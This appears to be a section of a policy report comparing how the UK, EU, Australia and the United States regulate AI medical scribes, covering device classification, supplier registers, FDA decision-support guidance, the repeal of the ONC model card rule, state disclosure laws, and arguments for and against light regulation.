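Device classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that software belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". This includes software that gives a diagnosis, provides decisive information for one, or is claimed to support a clinician's diagnostic work. An independent body must certify a Class IIa device before it goes on sale. A scribe that has a medical purpose but doesn't allow direct diagnosis would normally fall into Class I.

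Two of the MHRA's examples show how much a scribe's status depends on its maker's claims. Both scribes only summarise conversations. One isn't a device because its maker describes it as an administrative aid, but the other is, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". That claim might even put the second scribe in Class IIa under the MHRA's definition of direct diagnosis.

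A disclaimer doesn't exempt a scribe from device law. A scribe with an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses is a device even if the screen warns doctors not to rely on the suggestions. But an error doesn't turn an administrative product into a device. A summariser that adds a made-up allergy to aspirin, as one did in the census, stays outside device law, although the MHRA expects makers to reduce the risk of hallucinations through design.

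The MHRA also excludes software that suggests billing or diagnostic codes for conditions named in the conversation, fills in lists of medicines for a clinician to confirm, or drafts discharge summaries from the existing record. These tools remain outside medical device law as long as the maker doesn't intend them to add new information that affects clinical decisions.

The MHRA justifies its position by comparing scribes to software that reproduces a medical textbook or summarises a meeting of experts. Doctors may use the result in a diagnosis, but the software's own purpose is documentation. The textbook comparison is weak for summaries, because summarising, unlike faithful copying, involves choosing which symptoms to keep. The meeting comparison is better. Neither comparison shows that a summary is low-risk, because the legal test depends on a product's purpose, not on how much harm its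 mistakes could do.

### What Class I registration checks

Class I status, which NHS England required of summarising scribes until July 2026, depends mostly on the maker's own declaration. According to MHRA's *Guidance on Class I medical devices*, the maker confirms the class, checks the product against the legal requirements, evaluates the clinical evidence and prepares technical documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the UKCA mark on the product. An outside body has to approve the device only if it is sterile or has a measuring function, and neither normally applies to a scribe.

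The maker then registers the product, giving its own details, the device's name and class, and a copy of the declaration. The fee is £300 a year for each category of device. The MHRA can ask for the technical documents, but its *Register medical devices to place on the market* states that registration is not "any form of accreditation, certification, approval or endorsement". A company can therefore register a scribe without the MHRA having read any of the notes the scribe writes.

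NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), a notice to companies about its planned register of suppliers, required "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", which doesn't exist. A hospital manager who read that phrase could easily have believed that the regulator had tested the products.

Class I status still has some value. The maker must have a system for monitoring the product after sale, report serious incidents to the MHRA, correct faults and produce evidence if the regulator asks. Ontario's vendors made similar declarations about their scribes, but to a purchasing agency and without these continuing duties under device law.

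Few makers advertised that they had registered their scribes as medical devices. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribes in a November 2025 search. The makers of nine claimed Class I status, but only six of those nine could be found on the MHRA's register. Some of the others may have been registered without their makers mentioning it, and 15 of the 118 were not available to British users. Even so, seven months after NHS England's guidance, a doctor would have had trouble identifying a registered scribe.

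### Warnings and a register of suppliers

In June 2025, Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, ordered NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers whose scribes didn't meet its standards. He warned of risks to clinical safety and patients' data, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. NHS England added that the local hospital trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product.

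This put pressure on buyers, who had no simple way to find out which products complied. NHS England opened its register seven months later, on 16 January 2026, with 19 suppliers. More than a hundred firms were thought to be supplying the NHS, according to an HSJ report carried by Patient Safety Learning, so about four in five were missing. By 8 October the register had 30 suppliers. One is Anima, whose record-summarising tool wrongly described a London patient as diabetic, although the register covers scribes, not that tool.

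The launch announcement, NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), describes the technology as producing summaries "accurately" while "ensuring data protection". But according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, endorses none of them, and leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to local organisations. The register's main advantage is that hospitals can read the evidence each supplier has submitted instead of requesting it product by product.

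### Replies to the July 2026 decision

The government had wanted to remove obstacles to scribes for some time. In September 2025, it complained in the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* that regulatory uncertainty was holding the technology back. The July decision brought Britain closer to the United States, where note-writing software is largely outside device law.

Suppliers welcomed the change. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade body, calls the earlier rule a cautious interim position and argues that regulation should be proportionate to risk. It objects to a framework that imposes "identical requirements" on a scribe and on an algorithm that reads medical images.

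The old rule didn't do that. A summariser needed only Class I status, which its maker could declare, while software that diagnoses from images would normally need an independent certificate. The fee was also small, but preparing the technical documents and clinical evaluation must cost much more than £300, particularly for a new company. techUK gives no figures for the cost or the delay.

Doctors' organisations were less happy. The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that scribes are "inference machines" because they judge which facts matter enough to include. It fears that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals, and that similar products will face different rules depending on how their makers market them. The MHRA's own example of two identical summarisers supports the second concern.

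Anne Kinderlerer, the college's digital health lead, also warned that the decision could leave hospitals with a patchwork of tools that don't connect to patients' records. NHS England and the MHRA had partly addressed this in a joint letter on the day of the decision, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). They told hospitals to buy scribes that work with their record system, whatever the product's legal status.

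BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports some experts' concern about lossy compression, in which software discards sound it treats as unimportant before transcribing the rest. If it discards a quiet "not", nobody can recover the word from the transcript. Phone calls and music files also use lossy compression, usually without losing words, so testing scribes with and without compression would be more useful than a general objection to the method.

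According to techUK, hospitals can still insist on buying only registered devices. This may not work, because the MHRA tells makers to register a product only if it meets the definition of a device. The maker of a plain summariser would have to claim a medical purpose before registering it. A hospital would do better to write the lost duties into the contract by requiring the supplier to monitor errors, report serious incidents and give notice of updates. The joint letter already recommends contractual rights to audit the product and deal with new risks when the underlying model changes.

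The decision therefore removed less protection than some critics implied, since nobody independent had been testing the notes. But it did remove the maker's duty under device law to monitor a summarising scribe and report serious incidents. That duty matters because individual doctors would struggle to spot a fault that affects one note in a thousand. NHS England could restore much of this protection by making incident reporting a condition of joining its register.

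### The commission's proposals

The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the commission reported a year later. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the commission's main proposals. New AI devices would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once they had performed safely in practice. Makers would have to monitor them continuously, the public could look up safety information about each device, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers.

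The commission also found that regulators have a limited understanding of many AI products' risks and benefits because makers declare the products Class I themselves. Some products may need more scrutiny than self-registration before use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission recommended a clearer definition of a medical device and fines for makers that break the law.

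The definition of a medical device matters most for scribes, because better monitoring of devices won't help with a summariser that isn't one. Participants in an MHRA workshop in February 2026 had anticipated this problem. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that they favoured some oversight of non-device products used in healthcare, and thought that a product's actual functions and risks should count for more than its maker's stated intent. The products they discussed included a scribe that its maker, Tortus, had declared a Class I device. The report warns that even a low error rate can affect many patients when a product is widely used.

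The government promised a formal response to the commission. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has begun to examine scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* notes that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents may not be developed enough to reveal new risks. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

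### Did the rules improve the notes?

There is no good evidence that England's rules have made notes more accurate or less biased. The study that NHS England cites most prominently covered more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. With a scribe, clinicians spent 23.5% more of their appointment time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. These gains are useful, but they concern time, and the study didn't compare scribes that met the rules with scribes that didn't.

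The rules could have helped indirectly by pushing weak suppliers out of the market or making hospitals audit their notes. To test this, researchers could run the same recordings through scribes that had Class I status before July 2026 and scribes that never did. A difference in error rates wouldn't prove that registration caused it, because careful companies are probably more likely to register. Researchers would learn more by repeating the test each year on the same products to see whether those released from device law get worse.

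### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

A scribe sold in Belfast must meet different rules from one sold in London, because EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. Since 28 May 2026, makers have had to register nearly all devices in the EU's database before selling them in Northern Ireland or the EU.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a device also depends first on its intended purpose. Official EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for data, so a plain transcriber is probably not a device. A summariser is harder to classify. It selects and rewords information, which goes beyond storage, but its maker can argue that keeping records isn't a medical purpose. The MHRA's decision does not affect this argument.

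In the European Union, a scribe that counts as a device is classified more strictly than in Britain. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in Class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis such as osteoarthritis would need a certificate from an independent body. A summariser might need one too if a regulator decided it was a device, because doctors use its notes to make such decisions.

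The certificate can bring a product under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires an independent body to assess it. The diagnosing scribe would be high-risk, but the transcriber would not, and neither would a summariser that was in Class I or wasn't a device. Software for emergency triage is high-risk under a separate rule, so adding a triage feature could also make a scribe high-risk.

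Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, examine their data for bias, keep automatic logs and design the product so that people can oversee it. The requirement on bias goes further than anything in Class I registration, but it would have little effect on ordinary clinical notes if most scribes stay outside the high-risk category.

The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards that makers need were running late. In December 2025, it proposed a revision of device law under which most of the high-risk rules would not apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could then add comparable requirements to device law. Makers would avoid two overlapping sets of rules, but patient protection would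 depend on what the Commission added.

From 2 February 2025, the Act also required organisations that supply or use AI to take steps to ensure that their staff understood it well enough for their work. This duty applies whether or not the AI counts as a medical device. For a hospital that uses scribes, it would reasonably include teaching doctors about omissions and automation bias. The November 2025 proposal would remove this duty and instead require governments and the Commission to encourage staff training in AI.

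Australia's rule is much the same as Britain's current one. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, treats a scribe as a medical device if it analyses the conversation and suggests a diagnosis or treatment the clinician never mentioned, but not if it only turns the conversation into a written record. Scribes that count as devices generally need to be on the national register before sale. In 2025, the regulator warned that some scribes had gained diagnostic or treatment features without approval. A clinic can check for diagnostic features by recording a mock consultation in which the doctor never states a diagnosis, then looking for one in the note. Australia is stricter than England on consent, because the national agency that registers health practitioners tells them to obtain patients' informed consent before recording.

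## The United States: note-writing software largely outside device law

Britain's regulator took most AI scribes out of device law by reinterpreting the rules. The US Congress had already done much the same by statute in December 2016, when it passed the 21st Century Cures Act. Most American AI scribes therefore need no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital system MedStar Health, said in an article carried by POZ that "there is currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribes at the federal level.

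### What Congress excluded

As in Britain, the law starts from the maker's intended purpose. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, and that the FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as billing. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) lists five kinds of software that the Cures Act excludes from the definition of a device: administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer or display of test and device data, and limited decision support for clinicians.

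The exclusion for patient records fits scribes best. According to an FDA report on the exclusions, it applies only if the maker doesn't intend the software to interpret or analyse the records. The Digital Medicine Society says it also covers only record systems certified under a federal programme, and a scribe sold separately may not be certified. But its maker can argue that writing down a consultation isn't a medical purpose, so the product isn't a device and doesn't need an exclusion. The MHRA accepted a similar argument in July 2026.

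Congress wrote the exclusion when record software mostly stored what clinicians typed. An AI scribe also selects which of the patient's statements to keep, and the Royal College of Physicians in Britain considers this a form of inference. The American exclusion, however, depends on whether the maker intends the software to interpret records for a medical purpose, and a maker can plausibly say that it intends only to document the visit.

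The maker normally decides whether its product is a device, without asking the FDA first. The agency can disagree later, and Bass, Berry & Sims warn that it may treat a company's advertising as evidence of intended use. They also report that companies with nearly identical products can reach different conclusions about whether device law applies.

### Four conditions for software that gives advice

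Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can also stay outside device law, if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026, sets out how the agency reads them:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms and single test results, or from well-supported sources such as clinical guidelines.
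3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the software, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing patient information. Makers may meet the condition in another way.

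The January guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, had argued that the agency's approach could conflict with the law's original intent (Craven, *Gottlieb*, 2025). Critics including the chairman of the Senate's health committee also thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA changed the guidance without first seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review (2026).

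The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers such a recommendation a "specific output", which fails the third condition. But it now says it won't enforce device law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that normally lists several possible diagnoses but gives only one when the alternatives are very unlikely.

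### Features that would make a scribe a device

The guidance has no example of an AI scribe. The table applies the guidance's reasoning to the invented patient with the painful knee, starting with a plain scribe and adding one feature at a time.

| Feature | What the scribe does | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| None | Writes that she stopped her blood-pressure tablets because of dizziness | Not a device |
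| Billing | Suggests a code for the visit | Not a device |
| Drug warning | Notes that ibuprofen can interact with her tablets, and cites the drug's labelling | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| List of diagnoses | Suggests osteoarthritis, a torn cartilage or gout, with the evidence for each | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Single diagnosis | Suggests only osteoarthritis, with the evidence | No enforcement if no other option is clinically appropriate |
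| Unexplained advice | Ranks treatments without showing the basis | Device |
| Urgent alert | Warns of a possible blood clot and tells the doctor to act now | Device |
| Voice analysis | Diagnoses a chest infection from the sound of her cough | Device |
| Advice to the patient | Sends her its own treatment recommendations | Device, although the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk software |

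A scribe can therefore do much more in the United States than in Britain before device law applies. Under the MHRA's rules, a scribe that suggested "possible osteoarthritis, consider X-ray" would be a device. In the United States, its maker could add the other likely diagnoses, show the evidence for the suggestions and keep the scribe outside device law.

An urgent blood clot alert could save a life, but the software needs FDA oversight because the doctor has no time to check it. The FDA reasons, sensibly, that automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly. But doctors in the experiment with draft messages also missed errors when nothing was urgent. The exclusion for slower decisions depends on clinicians checking the software's reasoning when they can.

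Language models also fit the fourth condition poorly. A model can cite a guideline for its suggestion even if something else in the record produced the suggestion. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, most of GPT-5.4's responses didn't mention the false assertion the researchers had added to the question. A doctor who reads the cited guideline can still judge whether the advice is sound, which may be enough, but can't be sure that the guideline was the real basis for the advice.

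The second condition could exclude some of these products from the exemption. In an example about radiology reports, the FDA states that software remains a device if it uses information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A scribe that suggests diagnoses from a model's general training, without consulting named guidelines, might therefore count as a device. The guidance isn't legally binding, so a company could dispute this in court.

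A single product can contain both device and non-device functions. If a vendor adds an urgent alert to its scribe, the FDA can regulate the alert without regulating the note-writing. Hospitals should therefore ask about device status again after each major update, which may have added a function that device law covers.

The FDA is reconsidering parts of this system. In July 2026 it asked for evidence on how the excluded software affects patient safety, including evidence on clinicians' training and overreliance. It will use the responses for a report that the Cures Act requires every two years. In August it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency proposes judging a tool's risk by how strongly it directs its user or acts by itself, and by the consequences of a wrong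 output. A scribe that omits a drug allergy from a note would score low on the first measure but could score high on the second. However, the paper does not change policy, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes, and it concerns products that are already devices.

### The model card rule and its repeal

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), tried to make AI in record systems more transparent. ONC certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC adopted a rule in December 2023 requiring makers of certified systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, such as how to use a tool, its known risks and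 how the maker maintains it.

The requirement took effect in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the repeal, counts 31 items that makers had to disclose, including who funded the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. People called these disclosures a model card or compared them to a food nutrition label. Makers also had to manage the tools' risks.

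This rule probably never covered most AI scribes. It applied to decision-support tools supplied with the certified system, such as sepsis risk scores. A scribe that only drafts a note doesn't predict anything about the patient, and many scribes come from separate companies. Still, the rule was the nearest thing to a federal requirement that makers of clinical AI show their evidence, and it could have become a template for regulating scribes.

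In December 2025 the agency proposed to remove the model cards, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It finalised a smaller package on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule will remove 14 criteria, change seven and keep 39. The removals include the model cards and the duty to manage risks. GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the date most of the rule takes effect, so the old requirements formally remain in force for about three more weeks.

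According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects the whole package to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. Because that figure includes all the other deleted requirements, it shows little about what the model cards cost.

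A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, so it mattered little whether doctors opened them. This is a good reply to the agency's first reason, although the blog gives no figures on how often committees used the cards.

The agency's third reason is weak for software that the FDA doesn't regulate. Many decision-support tools in record systems meet the Cures Act's conditions, so referring their safety to the FDA leaves them without a safety regulator. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for such tools, which is slightly too pessimistic because the FDA's fourth condition still gives makers a reason to disclose their data and validation results. But a maker can decide for itself that it has disclosed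 enough, and the condition doesn't apply to a scribe that makes no recommendations.

Ratwani had feared that the repeal would also weaken the requirements that make records easy to use, but Pennic reports that the agency kept its basic standards for usability and quality management in the final rule.

### What the states require

States have mostly regulated what clinicians must tell patients about AI, and have set few rules on how accurate the software must be. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. A letter or email must begin with a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

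No notice is required if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a reason to have someone check each draft, and it spares patients the same warning on every letter. But the exemption applies even if the professional misses errors in the message. The faulty messages that doctors approved in Biro and colleagues' experiment could all have gone to Californian patients without a notice.

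AB 3030 also has little effect on clinical notes, because they aren't messages to patients. If a scribe turns the note into a summary for the patient to take home, the law applies to the summary unless a professional reviews it first.

Texas Senate Bill 1188, from 2025, lets clinicians use AI to help with diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient they are using AI. The law also requires electronic health records to be stored in the United States. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in relation to the patient's care, normally no later than the day the care begins. That wording is broad enough to include a scribe that only writes notes, whereas the AI provisions in Senate Bill 1188 concern diagnosis.

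Illinois has gone further for psychotherapy. Under a law from August 2025, a therapist who uses AI to record or transcribe a session must first tell the patient in writing what the AI is for and obtain consent. The law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions by itself but allows it to help prepare notes. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente said they couldn't explain where patients' recordings go, and the notice required in Illinois wouldn't necessarily include that information.

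A state can also act against false claims about accuracy without an AI-specific law. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, but agreed that in future it would explain how it calculated such figures, which buyers need to know to compare one company's rate with another's.

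In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation overriding some of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the rules in California, Texas and Illinois still bind clinicians unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

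### What voluntary schemes can enforce

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals assign responsibility for AI, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, check for bias, train staff and monitor each tool once it is in use. It also recommends that hospitals report AI-related safety problems confidentially, so that others can learn from them.

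These recommendations cover scribes whether or not device law does, and several would address faults that Ontario's buyers missed. A hospital that followed them would test a scribe for bias on its own patients and keep auditing the notes after updates. Confidential reporting could reveal a fault that appears too rarely for any one hospital to notice.

But the Joint Commission can't punish a hospital for ignoring the guidance, which isn't part of its accreditation standards. Medicare generally accepts accreditation as proof that a hospital meets its conditions for payment, so few hospitals could ignore the guidance if the commission made it a standard. The commission has instead planned a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI, and it can only withhold the certificate from hospitals that don't qualify.

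The guidance may gain some force indirectly. A patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does, and an insurer could ask whether a hospital follows it. It has less influence over small practices, many of which have no accreditation and no committee to carry out the checks. It binds vendors only if a hospital writes its recommendations into their contract.

### The argument for light regulation

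The argument for keeping this software outside device law starts from the fact that an AI scribe's draft has no effect until a licensed professional adopts it. Doctors have long signed notes written by students, typists and human scribes, and the FDA did not review those notes first. The doctor was in the room, knows the patient and can correct the draft, whereas a regulator would be checking a product's average performance on other people's consultations.

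Clinicians and vendors are also already liable under existing law. A careless doctor risks a malpractice suit and disciplinary action, and a hospital can sue a vendor for breach of contract. The lawsuits over recorded consultations show that patients can sue without a new AI law, and the Pieces settlement shows that a state can challenge an inflated accuracy claim under ordinary consumer law. These remedies target companies and clinicians who do something wrong, while a licensing rule also imposes costs on those who are careful.

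Delaying scribes also delays their benefits. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) describes scribes as likely to become one of the fastest-adopted technologies in healthcare history, with the potential to reduce paperwork that many clinicians resent. If a scribe saves a doctor 16 minutes a day, a year's delay would lose that doctor about 60 hours over 225 working days. For 10,000 doctors that is 600,000 hours, some of which they could have spent with patients. A rule that caused such a delay would have to prevent a good deal of harm to justify the lost time.

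Gottlieb makes a related point about software that does more than write notes. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* warns that treating advanced analytical tools as devices could impede or even block their integration into record systems. The article attributes much of their expected value to this integration, which lets the software combine many kinds of data about a patient. A scribe that flagged a forgotten allergy or a missed follow-up might prevent more errors than it caused, but its maker may leave the feature out if adding it means months of work on an FDA application.

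Rules also go out of date quickly. ONC adopted its model card rule a year after ChatGPT's release, enforced it from January 2025 and repealed it less than two years later. During that time vendors replaced their models repeatedly, and a disclosure written for one version could be wrong for the next. ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that removing requirements will let more companies enter the market and give providers more choice. Tom Keane, the agency's head, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling", according to Nonalgorithmic. Large vendors can afford a compliance department, so burdensome rules may protect them from smaller rivals with better products.

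Record-software makers broadly welcomed the final rule. Leigh Burchell, chair of their trade body, the EHR Association (2026), expected several of the changes to benefit both developers and providers, but her statement doesn't mention the model cards.

### The critics' reply

Ratwani and other critics can accept much of this and still object that it relies on doctors to catch errors, which they often fail to do. A faulty update can in a single day affect every hospital that uses the product, whereas a careless human scribe affects the notes of only a few doctors.

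Lawsuits leave gaps too. A patient who doesn't know that a fact is missing from the note won't sue over it. The wiretap suits concern consent, so a hospital could settle all of them and keep using a scribe that makes mistakes about drugs.

The figure for lost hours applies only if regulation keeps scribes off the market until an agency approves them. If regulators instead required monitoring after sale, a vendor could start selling at once, provided that it reported serious errors and told hospitals about updates, and doctors would save the same 16 minutes. The vendor would bear the cost and might pass some of it on in the price.

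When a product changes quickly, a fixed description of it becomes less useful, as the agency argued, but so does a hospital's original test of it. Critics would require new results after each update. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 disclosures in their contracts and to ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large health system has the bargaining power to do this, but a practice with three doctors probably doesn't. Thousands of hospitals separately asking for the same information could also cost more in total than one federal requirement.

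Nonalgorithmic cites Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance as an example of what outside checking can find. In the trial's first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors for problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These weren't necessarily AI errors, because the software may have been designed to refer some uncertain cases to a person. The public learned of the figures only because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

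No federal agency collects comparable records on scribes. The FDA's July request for evidence could uncover some, since it invited hospitals and vendors to report how software outside device law affects patients. But responding was voluntary, and a vendor that knows its product often omits allergies has little reason to report it. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) welcomes the agency's recent efforts to clarify which software counts as a device.
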